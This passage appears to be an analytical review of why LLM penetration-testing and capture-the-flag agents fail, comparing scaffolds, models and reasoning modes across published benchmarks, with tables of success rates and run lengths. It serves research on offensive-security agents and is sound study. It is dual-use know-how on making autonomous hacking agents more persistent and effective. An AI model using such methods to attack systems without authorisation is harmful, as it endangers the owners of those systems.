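Two results give reason to doubt this explanation. In XBOW's *Bypassing Filters and Exploiting Complex Cross-Site Scripting (XSS)*, the company's own agent beat a similar filtered challenge by finding an encoding that worked after several approaches had failed. It sent every attack shown with curl, a command-line program that fetches pages but cannot run the code in them. Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, ran OpenAI's coding agent Codex on all 104 challenges with GPT-5, the model Bouchari and colleagues used. Without an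 added browser tool, Codex still succeeded in 71.7% of its attempts at the 23 challenges that involve cross-site scripting.

Codex had a full Kali Linux system, so it may sometimes have found or installed a browser itself. The challenge servers may also check submitted attacks in their own browser, in which case the attacker doesn't need one. Dhakal and colleagues had to repair about 40 of the 104 targets before they could run the full set, so faulty targets could also explain some failures.

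The filter may have let the agent's input through because it was harmless. Under the HTML standard, a browser treats an opening angle bracket followed by a space as ordinary text, not as the start of a tag. Unless the site removed the space before displaying the page, the bypass gave the agent no way in.

Even so, the agent left too soon given the evidence it had. It believed it had beaten the filter, and one complete attempt would have taken a single step and might have exposed the problem with the space. Searching a dozen images for text was less promising than making that attempt, whether or not the bypass really worked.

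### Adding an evaluator and a planner

Bouchari and colleagues tested whether a more structured scaffold would keep agents on course. Their simplest design has only an executor, which explores, plans and attacks by itself. The next adds an evaluator, a second model that scores the executor's reason for each command before the command runs. The evaluator can reject a command up to three times, after which the command runs anyway. The fullest design also has a planner. A scouting step first explores the site to help the planner, which then gives its plan to both the executor and the evaluator.

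They ran each design three times on each challenge with GPT-5, making 90 runs per design.

| Design | Solved at least once (of 30) | Solved in all three runs | Successful runs (of 90) | Average steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | 19 | 12 | 45 | 31.56 |
| Executor and evaluator | 19 | 14 | 50 | 28.76 |
| Planner, executor and evaluator | 19 | 16 | 53 | 24.09 |

Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, also solved 19 challenges with the model Opus 4.5. It averaged 45.52 steps, but usage limits allowed only one run per challenge, so its consistency is unknown. The choice of model affected what an agent could solve at all much more than the agent's design did. With the older GPT-4.1, the lone executor solved nine.

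The extra parts seem to have made the agents more reliable without making them more capable. On the 19 challenges that it solved at least once, the lone executor failed in 12 of its 57 runs, while the planned design failed in four. Those failures are better explained by leaving a promising path or by bad luck than by lack of skill, since the same agent solved the same challenge on another try. The difference of eight successes in 90 runs could be due to chance, although the results improve with each added part.

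The evaluator may have introduced another loop. Bouchari and colleagues think failing runs tended to get stuck in a cycle where the evaluator rejected an action and the executor revised it. In the design without a planner, the evaluator stepped in about three times per failed run and once per successful run on easy challenges, seven and three times on medium ones, and seven and four times on hard ones.

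But failed runs were also much longer, and seven rejections spread over about 40 steps are not much of a loop. Rejections made up a smaller share of steps in failed runs than in successful ones on the easy challenges (6% against 11%), and only a slightly larger share on the medium (16% against 14%) and hard ones (19% against 16%).

A more convincing weakness is that the evaluator judged each action without seeing the rest of the run. Searching one more image can look reasonable every time, just as each of Claude Opus 5's repeated tasks did. An evaluator that can compare actions against a plan can detect that the image search has nothing to do with getting past the filter. This only helps if the plan is right, and the planner identified the correct vulnerability in 23 of the 30 challenges. No agent solved any of the other seven.

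### Stopping early when a solution exists

With the planner, the agent also gave up sooner on easy and medium challenges. With only an evaluator, failed runs lasted an average of 50 steps on easy challenges, 44 on medium ones and 37 on hard ones. Adding the planner cut the average to 43 on easy challenges and 37 on medium ones, but didn't change it on hard ones. By a rough calculation from these averages, about half of the steps the planner saved came from failed runs ending earlier, and the rest came from solving more challenges and solving them faster.

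Bouchari and colleagues count this as an improvement, because the agent stops when success is unlikely instead of using up its budget. But all of these challenges have solutions, so the agent misjudged the target each time it quit.

The agent was probably right about its own chances in most of these cases. Of the planned design's 37 failed runs, 33 were on the 11 challenges that it never solved. Another ten steps would be unlikely to rescue many of those runs, though nobody tested this by letting them continue.

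The agent's response to the failed plan is more questionable. Bouchari and colleagues describe this kind of design as one where the executor follows the plan without replanning. The plan's failure was a good reason to leave that path, but the agent treated it as a reason to leave the target. A human tester with ten steps left would try to think of a second plan.

Dhakal and colleagues found that stopping early can reduce the number of challenges an agent solves. They ran the coding agents Codex, OpenCode and Pi twice each on the 104 challenges, with the same model and spending limit per challenge. Codex solved 70 both times, OpenCode solved 57 and 54, and Pi solved 58 and 46. OpenCode and Pi stopped exploring earlier on many of the challenges they failed. They spent about $0.17 on a failed challenge, while Codex spent about $0.51. Dhakal and colleagues conclude that stopping earlier gave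 OpenCode and Pi fewer chances to recover from early dead ends.

Stopping early looks less harmful when cost is taken into account. OpenCode quit early and started again from scratch, and its two passes solved 67 challenges between them for $23.86. A single pass by Codex, which persisted longer, solved 70 for $27.71. The comparison is loose because the three agents differ in more than their persistence, and Codex also spent more on the challenges it solved.

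Claude Code stopped even sooner in the *Staying on the Attack Path* experiment, where it ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro with a limit of 40 rounds. Its failed runs ended after an average of 20.5 rounds on hard challenges, compared with 34.7 on medium ones, and it solved none of the hard ones. The researchers' own agent solved 75% of the hard challenges with the same model, so most were solvable with a better scaffold.

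The instructions may be part of the cause. Claude Code's prompt allowed it to report failure after a thorough effort and included a warning that not all challenges have answers. That advice is sensible on a real system but was misleading in this test. Extra rounds alone would probably not have helped much, though. Pentest-R1, another agent in the same test, solved only 8% of the hard challenges, even though it used all 40 rounds on every one it failed.

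### Jumping between exploits and stalling on one

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) saw both errors when they compared three coding agents in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*. The agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with o4-mini and Gemini Code Assist with Gemini 2.5 Pro, all given the same prompt and tools. The targets were 120 samples from Vulhub, a public collection of vulnerable software packaged for testing.

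Codex and Gemini Code Assist found fewer places to attack and often chose slow methods, such as lengthy password guessing. They could stay on the same command for a long time without detecting that it wasn't working. They also kept pausing to ask the user what to do, against their instructions. Neither got beyond basic scanning and information gathering.

Claude Code monitored its commands, ended the ones that stalled, and sometimes ran two tasks at once and dropped the less useful one. But it also left paths for no visible reason, and Wang and colleagues describe it as doing whatever comes to "mind" first. It might look for an exploit in Metasploit, a standard library of ready-made attacks, then abruptly switch to searching GitHub. It might also download a promising script, then abandon it to write a new exploit for a different target.

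Claude Code, the agent that jumped around, still did by far the best of the three, because an agent that switches readily abandons stalled commands as well as good paths. It also had the stronger model, and the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the switching from that of the model. Wang and colleagues ran Claude Code with o4-mini and another agent with Sonnet 4.5, but neither combination confirmed an exploitable weakness on any target. The switching may have made Claude Code's results less stable. In repeated tests, it solved only 75% of the targets in all three attempts.

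In their case study, a series of detours delayed Claude Code in finding its target, an old version of ActiveMQ, a program that passes messages between other software. Claude Code began with a ping and an Nmap scan, but both failed because it lacked the necessary permissions. Adding "sudo", which runs a command as an administrator, would have fixed both. Instead, it turned to another network tool and wrote its own scanners in Python. These covered the first 100 ports, then the first 1,000, then a list of common ones, before it widened the search and found ActiveMQ on port 8191.

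The agent kept changing course after that. While trying to find out which version was running, it switched to guessing default passwords. It spent a long time setting up a Metasploit attack, then dropped it to look at a script from another site. It never matched the version to the best available exploit, and wasted time on two worse ones.

The missing "sudo" is the clearest mistake among these examples. Claude Code needed a port scan before it could do anything else, unlike AutoPT's agent, which kept repairing an Nmap scan it didn't need.

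Claude Code took 26 steps in total, while Wang and colleagues' planning system took three. These counts exaggerate the difference, because a single step of the planning system could include several scans.

### Leads that agents never tried

Some agents identify a good lead and then don't pursue it. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces an agent called CTFAgent, which had up to 30 rounds per challenge with GPT-4-Turbo. In some failed runs, the agent's first approach proved wrong and it correctly named the next vulnerability to try. Instead of trying it, the agent filled its remaining rounds with irrelevant text, including remarks on the significance of CTF competitions.

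In this failure, the agent made the right decision but didn't carry it out. Ji and colleagues don't say how often this happened. They give it as one of two reasons that runs reached the round limit. Runs that reached the limit make up 23 failures on the easier of their two challenge sets and 79 on the harder one. The other reason is that CTFAgent worked through interactive programs a little at a time, so it could run out of rounds while making progress. CTFAgent explicitly gave up once on the easier set and 67 times on the harder one.

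An agent can also dismiss a lead without testing it. In *AEGIS*, Tung, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran two agents, both using Claude Sonnet 4.5, three times each on a 46-machine network built for a military cyber defence exercise. One of them, Happe and Cito's planner-and-executor system Cochise, rejected exploits because the version numbers did not match, although an exploit sometimes works on versions that its documentation doesn't list. Tung and colleagues say that skilled testers would usually try the exploit anyway.

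A mismatched version is evidence against an exploit, but the exploit may still be worth testing if the test is quick. Suppose the mismatch cuts the chance of success to 5% and the test takes a minute. If the next best lead has a 50% chance and takes an hour, the doubtful exploit has about six times the chance of success per minute. Tung and colleagues call the rejected exploit potentially workable but don't report that it would have succeeded. The other agent, OpenHands, did break into the network in all three of its runs, so a way in existed.

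Cochise never got in. In every run, it kept working on minor information leaks in one web server and neglected other machines where it might have been able to run code. Tung and colleagues list its untested assumptions and its narrow focus as separate faults, but the assumptions could help cause the narrow focus, because an agent that rules out alternatives without trying them has little left to do except continue with its current target.

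## How often these errors occur and how much effort they waste

Researchers tend to publish transcripts in which something striking happened, so individual examples can't show how common each error is. Measuring that requires classifying a whole sample of failed runs. Deng and colleagues classified 200 failed runs, 40 each from PentestGPT, AutoPT, PentestAgent, VulnBot and Cochise. The targets were XBOW's 104 web challenges, 13 practice machines and GOAD.

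### Sorting 200 failed runs by cause

Two researchers read the runs independently, based their categories on what they saw, and settled disagreements by discussion. The shares add up to 100%, so the researchers seem to have assigned each run one main cause.

| Cause of failure | Share of runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tool or incorrect syntax | 26% | The agent chose a suitable attack but could not carry it out |
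| Misread output or lack of knowledge | 16% | The agent did not understand a result or a technique |
| Context forgetting | 18% | The agent lost earlier findings, such as credentials |
| Premature commitment | 16% | The agent went deep into one path without enough scouting and missed easier ones |
| Exploration-exploitation imbalance | 12% | The agent kept gathering information and never attacked |
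| Multi-step chain failures | 12% | The agent completed separate stages but could not link them |

The first two causes are capability gaps, and the other four are failures of planning and memory. Deng and colleagues trace all four to the agents' inability to estimate how hard a task is. Their redesigned agent is meant to correct this.

Only premature commitment and the exploration-exploitation imbalance directly concern when to leave a path. Despite its name, premature commitment is a form of fixation, in which the agent settles on a path too early and stays too long. The imbalance is unfocused enumeration. An agent that has lost a password or can't connect two successful steps may behave similarly, but it hasn't necessarily misjudged its options.

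These two categories cover 56 of the 200 runs, or 28%. The true share of runs with a stopping error is probably higher, because the coding has no category for premature switching or exact repetition.

Assigning only one cause to each run also hides overlaps between causes. On a practice machine called Falafel, the original PentestGPT extracted scrambled passwords from a database and made 47 failed attempts to crack them with different wordlists and rules. The format of the administrator's scrambled password pointed to another way past the login. According to Deng and colleagues, the model's context had degraded too much for it to reconsider the format. Someone classifying this failure could reasonably call it premature commitment or forgetting.

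The causes of failure vary with the length of the attack. Capability gaps made up 68% of failures on the short web challenges, while planning and memory failures made up 79% on GOAD. In a longer attack, an agent has more decisions to get wrong and more findings to forget. But Deng and colleagues give percentages only for these two broad groups, so forgetting and broken chains, rather than loops, fixation or premature switching, could account for most of the increase.

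The overall shares therefore depend on the mix of targets, which is unclear. Deng and colleagues say they sampled proportionally across the three sets of targets, and web challenges make up 88% of the targets if GOAD counts as one. If web challenges also made up 88% of the sample, failures of planning and memory could account for at most about 40% of all failures, even if they caused every failure on the other targets. The reported share is 58%, so the sample must contain many more long attacks than proportional sampling would give. On a test made up mainly of short web challenges, premature commitment would presumably account for less than 16% of failures.

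A narrower definition makes repetition easier to count. *PrefixGuard* (2026), a study of general-purpose agents, examined 500 failed runs, 125 from each of four benchmarks. It recorded "repeated unsuccessful repair" when an agent tried at least twice to correct a problem and the problem remained. This happened in 119 runs (24%), ranging from 7 runs on one benchmark to 75 on another. The repetition didn't necessarily cause the failure, since a run could have several labels.

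Studies differ in what they count as one error. In a stalled run of the older PentestGPT, the agent spent roughly ten cycles guessing passwords for a remote-login service. Lovelace and colleagues, who treat all their counts as minimums, scored this as at least three instances of fixation, whereas Deng and colleagues would count the run once.

### How 3,024 attempts ended

Recording why each run ended takes less work than reading the run. Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, recorded this for 3,024 attempts at NYU CTF Bench, a collection of contest challenges from 2017 to 2023. They ran two agents, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, with GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each attempt had a budget of about $3.

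The researchers list five possible outcomes: solved, cost limit, unsolved, gave up and suspended. The agents solved the challenge in 158 attempts (5%), reached the cost limit in 1,296, gave up in 700 and were suspended in 870. These add up to all 3,024 attempts, so apparently none was labelled "unsolved".

| How failed attempts ended | EnIGMA (1,365 failures) | D-CIPHER (1,501 failures) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
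| Reached the cost limit | 58.1% | 33.5% | 45.2% |
| Suspended | 21.3% | 38.6% | 30.4% |
| Gave up | 20.6% | 27.9% | 24.4% |

These shares give extra weight to hard challenges. Each combination of agent and model had up to three attempts at a challenge, and the success rates imply that the six combinations solved 156 challenges between them. That is almost the same as the number of successful attempts, so the agents seem to have stopped attempting a challenge once they solved it. If so, a challenge that an agent couldn't solve would contribute three failures.

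An attempt is suspended when a program stops responding. The agent might have opened an interactive text editor and never regained control, or run a script that never finished. Any infinite loop in such a script is a fault in the program and doesn't mean the agent kept choosing the same action. A time limit on each command, like the one Happe and Cito set, would probably have returned control to the agent in many of these cases.

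Giving up accounted for 26.4% of failures on final-round challenges and 23.0% on qualifying-round challenges. Lee and colleagues take this difference as a sign that agents run out of ideas sooner on harder problems.

Runs most often end by reaching the cost limit, and this ending is the hardest to interpret. An agent can spend $3 by repeating one command, varying a hopeless attack, or listing files without using them, but also by trying ten different attacks once each or making slow progress on the right one. Lee and colleagues describe EnIGMA's runs as heavy on exploration, which suggests something different from a loop. Reaching the limit also doesn't mean that an agent made many decisions, because reading very long outputs can use up its money in a few steps.

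The attempts that reached the limit cost about $3 each, or nearly $3,900 in total. How much of that was wasted depends on what the agents were doing, which can't be determined from how the attempts ended.

*iOSWorld* (2026), a test of agents that operate a phone, does not separate loops from continued effort among the leading models' runs that used all 50 steps, because a person would have to read the runs to do so reliably. The researchers had tried an automatic rule that flagged three nearly identical actions in a row, but it also flagged harmless scrolling. Such a rule would probably also flag a hacking agent that was sensibly working through a short list of passwords.

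The rule did work for Qwen3.5, an openly available model whose loops were obvious. In one run the model made 38 identical swipes in a row, and in one version of the test the rule flagged half of the model's 119 failures. Automatic loop counts are therefore most reliable for models that loop in the most obvious way.

*Reveree* found a similar pattern of endings among 852 failed attempts to analyse compiled programs. Half ran out of budget, 25% ended with the agent giving up, and 19% reached a limit on planning rounds. On NYU's contest challenges, solved and unsolved runs progressed similarly until the agent had to identify the program's algorithm, a stage reached by 76% of solved runs and 46% of unsolved ones.

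Many of those agents probably ran out of money because they didn't understand the program, and leaving a path sooner would not have helped them much. On another set, picoCTF, the unsolved runs got through nearly every stage of analysis more often than the solved ones, and 95% of the unsolved runs identified the algorithm.

### Forty web targets on one machine

*CyberExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) measured the effort that agents spend on solved and unsolved targets. It ran 40 web challenges from past contests and training sites at the same time on a single virtual machine. The agents didn't know which services were vulnerable or how. The first version, from February 2026, tested Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V3. A revised version from May, renamed *CTFExplorer*, tested six models.

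An initial scan lists the services, and the scaffold assigns a separate team of agents to each. A team has up to seven agents that work in turn, each with a budget of $0.30. When one agent finishes, a supervisor model reviews its findings and failed approaches and writes a task for the next.

The scaffold makes each agent review its own conversation for unproductive patterns after spending 50% and 80% of its budget. When the money runs out, a separate step uses that review to decide whether to extend the budget, which it can do up to four times, or hand over to the next agent. Once three agents in a team have failed, a critic model joins and can interrupt the current agent to suggest another approach.

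A team stops when it finds the flag, runs out of agents or money, or meets a condition for giving up. The main condition for giving up is a set number of attempts without a finding of at least medium severity, after which the scaffold marks the target as a "dead end". Agents never have to choose between services, because the scaffold gives each service its own team and determines when that team is finished.

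A run on one website shows why such rules are hard to set. The first agent noticed that the site let visitors supply a time format. The second got an error indicating that its input reached the server's command interpreter, and the supervisor raised its confidence in this path from 55% to 75%. The third and fourth agents worked out how the site's filter blocked commands, and the fifth tried the usual ways around the filter without success.

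The critic judged the fourth and fifth agents to be stuck. It also suggested a technique that no agent had tried, and the sixth agent used it to get the flag. The attack took 36 rounds and cost about $4. A rule that ended work after five failed agents would have stopped this team just before it succeeded. At the end, the critic wrongly decided that the sixth agent had hallucinated the flag, although the system had already accepted it.

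Across all the models, unsolved targets took far more rounds than solved ones:

| Model | Correct flags (of 40) | Targets marked solved | Average rounds, solved | Average rounds, unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 10 | 18 | 57 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9 | 16 | 23 | 105 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 22 | 59 | 153 |
| Qwen 3 | 3 | 20 | 297 | 1,053 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 5 | 37 | 462 | 1,800 |

The number of targets marked solved makes this comparison less reliable. Rani and colleagues report this number for Opus and GPT-5.2, and it can be calculated from the averages for the other models. DeepSeek averaged 563 rounds over all 40 targets, which is possible only if 37 of them were marked solved, but it submitted only five correct flags. Wrong flags, or the same flag submitted for several targets, could explain the gap. In both cases, many of its "solved" runs were not real successes, and its average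 of 1,800 rounds for unsolved targets comes from only three targets.

Opus is the only model whose two counts are nearly equal. It spent about 90% of its rounds on targets it did not solve. Not all of that effort was wasted, since Opus averaged about 16 security findings per unsolved target, compared with six per solved one. A company that hired a tester would want to know about any real ones.

Rani and colleagues conclude that most failures come from pursuing incorrect hypotheses for a long time. The round counts don't establish this, because a team could test twenty different hypotheses in 100 rounds. The label "dead end" is also misleading, since all 40 challenges have a flag.

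The revised version also reports redundancy rates, which ranged from 0 to 4.76%. These low rates do not rule out frequent loops or fixation in the unsolved runs that lasted hundreds of rounds, because the measure counts repeated observations, not repeated commands. An agent that sends a hundred variations of one failing attack is fixated, but its redundancy rate stays low if each reply is slightly different.

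The rule for ending work on a target may have influenced how long teams persisted. A language model rates the severity of the findings in each agent's log. A team with many findings of medium or higher severity seldom meets the condition for a dead end, so it keeps going. Opus's runs produced 357 such findings, about nine per target, and Gemini's produced 14. Opus's teams used 173 agents in total and Gemini's used 95, although both models found nine correct flags.

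Rani and colleagues also varied the budget, giving GPT-5.2 and Opus ten agents with $0.15 each, seven with $0.30 each, or four with $1.00 each. GPT-5.2 had 25, 22 and 24 targets marked solved, respectively, and Opus had 10, 10 and 15. Opus may have done better with $1.00 per agent because each agent could work longer without interruption, but that setting also allowed more total spending, and a difference of five targets could be due to chance.

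Under every setting, solved targets used one or two agents on average, and unsolved ones used about four to nine. The scaffold brings in another agent only when the last one has failed to find a flag, so unsolved targets will use more agents almost by definition. The researchers instead interpret the difference as agents calling for more agents when they are uncertain.

### Why failed runs are longer

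The same problem affects any comparison of run lengths. A successful run ends as soon as the agent finds the flag, while a failed run continues until something else stops it. Suppose an agent never misjudges anything, has a 5% chance of finding the flag at every step, and has a limit of 100 steps. Its successful runs would average 19 steps, and its failed runs would always take 100. That five-to-one ratio is larger than any in the *CyberExplorer* results.

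Researchers have studied run length more closely in coding agents, which repair bugs in existing software. These agents usually decide when to submit a repair, so a step limit explains less of the difference in length between failed and successful runs. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared three such agents on two sets of tasks. Failed runs were longer than successful ones in every case, by 12.6% to 82.5%. The researchers suggest that stopping "doomed attempts" early could save computation.

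Stopping every run after a fixed number of steps would also cut off some successful runs. On one set of tasks, the agent OpenHands averaged 61 steps when it succeeded and 80 when it failed, but its longest successful run took 297 steps and its longest failed run took 296.

Failed runs can also be longer on average because hard tasks take more steps and fail more often. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps on every easy task and 60 on every hard one, whether it succeeds or not. It solves 90 of 100 easy tasks and 10 of 100 hard ones. Its successful runs average 24 steps and its failed runs average 56, because most of the failures are on hard tasks.

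Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, tested this explanation on 9,374 runs, in which 19 coding agents each attempted nearly all of the same 500 tasks. Every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14.0% to 111.9%. Every agent also took more steps on the tasks that fewer agents could solve.

They then compared successful and unsuccessful agents on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not. The result reversed, with successful agents taking an average of 44.0 steps and unsuccessful ones 39.6. Successful agents took more steps on 263 of the 416 tasks (63%).

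This is good evidence that a long failed run doesn't prove bad persistence, but it doesn't prove that persistence helps. Holding the task fixed still leaves differences between agents, and the better ones may simply be more thorough. Agents with higher success rates read more code before their first edit and tended to spend more of their steps on testing. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined six of the agents more closely and found that their habits were much the same on simple and complex repairs. The extra steps may therefore mostly reflect good working methods rather than a reluctance to quit.

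Two agents in the study each took 32 steps on the same bug. One read the code first, made several failed repairs, and eventually passed a test. The other started editing at the first step and alternated between edits and errors until the end. Partway through, a monitor that counted only steps and failed repairs would have classified both as stuck.

Run length also can't be used to tell when an agent abandons a good approach. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined 12 tasks that no agent solved, even though each needed only a small repair. In ten of them, the best-performing agents repaired the wrong part of the program or misjudged how far the repair should extend. In one, the agent found the correct repair but then abandoned it.

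Success doesn't prove that an agent persisted for good reasons. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, cites earlier research in which many successful runs depended on fragile trial and error.

Difficulty may have a different effect in hacking, because agents sometimes give up sooner on harder targets, as Bouchari and colleagues' agent did when it had an evaluator but no planner. Pooling easy and hard targets could then make failed runs look shorter than they would if the comparison were limited to targets of similar difficulty.

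Memorised solutions could shorten successful runs. Lee and colleagues found that their agents solved 14.4% of the old contest challenges but 6.3% of new ones in live contests, and they suspect that the models had seen some of the old solutions in training. When they told D-CIPHER to rely only on its own reasoning, it succeeded in 35 of 360 combinations of challenge and model, compared with 49 without that instruction.

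A fairer comparison would use many runs of the same agent on the same target and compare the successful runs with the failed ones. Mehtiyev and Assunção could not do this because they had only one run of each agent on each task. Failed runs would still tend to be longer, because a successful run ends when the agent finds the flag and a failed one continues to the limit. To measure wasted effort, researchers would also have to identify when another path became the better choice and count only the steps after that. Some of PentestGPT's 47 attempts to crack the Falafel passwords came before that point, so they were not wasted.

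## Whether reasoning models judge dead ends better than chat models

A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it acts, which might help it notice sooner that an attack is going nowhere. People who call reasoning models better hackers can mean that the models complete more attacks, repeat themselves less, or recognise dead ends sooner. An agent can improve in one of these ways without improving in the others. It might complete more attacks only because it writes better commands, or it might stop repeating commands but keep trying variations of a hopeless attack.

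Most of the evidence concerns completed attacks. Happe and Cito counted the accounts their agents took over on GOAD, and professional testers read the logs and commented on the agents' choices. Deng and colleagues compared the same models' completion rates with reasoning on and off. Neither study compared how long reasoning and chat models stayed on a path that was no longer worth pursuing.

### Five configurations on GOAD

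Happe and Cito tested five configurations. One paired an o1 planner with a GPT-4o executor, and in the other four a single model did both jobs. Those four models were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which are chat models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3, which are reasoning models. The version of Qwen3 was small and ran on a single rented graphics processor.

The agent started each run with control of a Linux machine inside the network and a list of possible usernames. Happe and Cito ran each configuration until two runs in a row produced nothing new. The pairing of o1 and GPT-4o took the longest to reach that point, at six runs, so they gave every configuration six runs of up to two hours each.

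Three testers with 7 to 14 years of experience read the logs and counted the accounts taken over. They also counted near-misses, where a well-chosen attack failed because of a small mistake, such as an extra exclamation mark in a password. A "lead" was a concrete weakness that the planner had written down but not followed up by the end of the run.

| Configuration | Type | Accounts taken over in six runs | Runs with at least one account | Near-misses per run | Leads left per run | Planning rounds per run |
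|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Chat | 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 33.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 2 | 2 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 26.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Reasoning | 5 | 5 | 2.2 | 5.5 | 62.5 |
| o1 with GPT-4o | Reasoning planner | 11 | 6 | 1.8 | 6.7 | 45.7 |
| Qwen3 | Reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 46.8 |

Gemini and the o1 pairing took over at least one account in 11 of their 12 runs, compared with 3 of 12 for the chat models, a gap that is unlikely to be luck. In his netidee retrospective, Happe writes that reasoning models "dramatically outperformed" standard ones. But that leaves out Qwen3, which Happe and Cito discuss separately because it did so badly. With Qwen3 included, reasoning models succeeded in 11 of 18 runs, and the evidence for a difference is much weaker.

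The chat models chose suitable attacks nearly as often as the reasoning models. GPT-4o had 13 successes and near-misses combined, DeepSeek-V3 had 16, Gemini had 18, and o1 with GPT-4o had 22. The configurations differed more in how many of those attacks they finished. Happe and Cito report that the chat models' planners failed to follow up on their initial findings. The planners may have left good paths too soon, or they may have forgotten or misunderstood what they had found.

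Speed also affected the results, because a faster agent could make more decisions in two hours. For every 100 planning rounds, Gemini and DeepSeek-V3 each compromised 1.3 accounts and GPT-4o compromised 1.0. Only o1 with GPT-4o did clearly better per round, at 4.0. Gemini's advantage over the chat models may therefore come from making more decisions rather than better ones. Gemini was faster partly because of Google's servers, but Happe and Cito also think that reasoning models wrote clearer tasks, which the executor could finish sooner.

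The o1 pairing was also expensive. Its average run cost $23.28, enough for nine runs with GPT-4o alone. At GPT-4o's average rate, nine runs would compromise three accounts, compared with 1.8 for one run of the pairing, although some of those three would probably be duplicates.

### Staying on one server or moving between several

The two successful reasoning configurations behaved very differently. Gemini concentrated on the same domain-controlling server and followed much the same sequence of tasks in every run. The o1 planner moved between servers, looking for easy openings on each. Happe and Cito suspected that Gemini's consistency might come from its temperature setting, which controls the randomness of a model's output and which they had set to zero. Gemini was just as consistent when they raised it to 0.8.

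The planner that switched more took over about twice as many accounts, which is consistent with a network that has many ways in. Happe and Cito suggest that a more "free-wheeling" model may be better at strategy. Gemini's focus on one server looks like fixation, but confirming that would require evidence that Gemini had stronger leads on another target at the time.

The number of leads left untried doesn't show whether reasoning models judge dead ends better than chat models. Gemini and the o1 pairing left an average of 6.1 leads untried per run, and the chat models left 3.3. Happe and Cito take these untried leads as a reason to let the agents run longer. But a fixated agent would also leave many leads untried, and an agent that runs for more rounds has more chances to find leads. Per planning round, Gemini left slightly fewer leads untried than either chat model.

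Qwen3 is a reasoning model, but it still got caught in a loop. It could write a plan, pick a task and carry it out, but it failed to add the result to the plan, so the planner chose the same task again, typically a network scan. In its longest run, Qwen3 went through 92 planning rounds with about one command in each. It sometimes switched its goal from attacking the network to writing policies for responding to security incidents, then stopped when it considered the policies finished.

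Happe and Cito attribute Qwen3's loop to its poor ability to summarise and combine information, not to a lack of hacking knowledge. The loop is therefore weak evidence about its judgement, because a planner can't recognise a dead end if its plan doesn't record that the task has already been done.

The scaffold also limited how stuck any of the models could get. The blog post *Adding Plan-and-Execute Planner* (2024) proposes a separate planner for agents that pursue one attack and never leave it. All five configurations had such a planner, and the executor had to report back after ten rounds on any task. Even so, in the final version of the study, from August 2025, Happe and Cito list "going down rabbit holes" among the limitations they found.

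### The same models with thinking off and on

Deng and colleagues ran GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro with thinking mode on and off in five scaffolds, including their own PentestGPT v2. This is close to a controlled test because the model, scaffold and targets stay the same. However, a recent model with thinking turned off isn't quite the same as an older chat model, since the rest of its training is newer too.

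The table gives the percentage of XBOW's 104 web challenges that each combination completed, first with thinking off and then with it on.

| Scaffold | GPT-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | 45 → 53 | 47 → 54 | 41 → 48 |
| AutoPT | 43 → 50 | 44 → 51 | 38 → 45 |
| PentestAgent | 52 → 61 | 54 → 60 | 46 → 54 |
| VulnBot | 48 → 56 | 50 → 58 | 43 → 51 |
| PentestGPT v2 | 76 → 85 | 81 → 91 | 76 → 79 |

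Every combination of scaffold and model improved with thinking on. The four older scaffolds gained between 6 and 9 points, and PentestGPT v2 gained 9, 10 and 3. Deng and colleagues describe the gain as 6 to 10 points throughout, which overlooks the 3-point gain with Gemini. At least two of the thinking-on scores are the best of three trials. PentestGPT v2's best score was 91% with Opus and 85% with GPT-5.2, but its averages were 89% and 83%.

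On the 13 practice machines, thinking added one or two machines in every combination. On GOAD, it added one of the five hosts in seven of the 15 combinations and made no difference in the other eight.

Averaged over all 15 combinations, completion rose with thinking by about 7 percentage points on the web challenges and about 9 on both the practice machines and GOAD. The gain should be largest on GOAD, where failures of planning and memory are most common, if thinking mainly helps agents choose between paths, and largest on the web challenges if it mainly helps them write working commands. The difference between the gains is too small to favour either explanation, especially since the GOAD figure depends on only seven extra hosts.

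PentestGPT v2 provides another indirect test because its planner estimates how hard each path is and prunes the ones that look hopeless. If thinking gave a model the same ability, v2's lead over the older scaffolds should shrink when thinking is on. On the web challenges, its lead over the best older scaffold averaged 27 points whether thinking was on or off. But much of that lead comes from v2's better tools, which could hide a change in the value of its planner.

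Thinking also uses more tokens, and Deng and colleagues don't compare the two modes at equal cost. An agent without thinking might have made another attempt with the tokens it saved. Spending more on a model also doesn't guarantee better results. In ProjectDiscovery's *Watching Agents Work*, the strongest openly available model, Kimi K3, cost $24.09 to run on 54 targets, while the most expensive one cost $36.64.

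### From GPT-4o to GPT-5

Deng and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with GPT-5, a reasoning model, in the four older scaffolds and Cochise. GPT-5 completed 6 to 15 percentage points more of the web challenges, 11 on average. Bouchari and colleagues saw a larger gain on their 30 challenges, from 9 solved with GPT-4.1 to 19 with GPT-5.

The models in these comparisons differ in much more than reasoning. GPT-5 is newer and may know more about security tools and follow instructions better. Turning thinking on within one model added only about 7 points, so part of the advantage of reasoning models over older chat models probably comes from these other differences.

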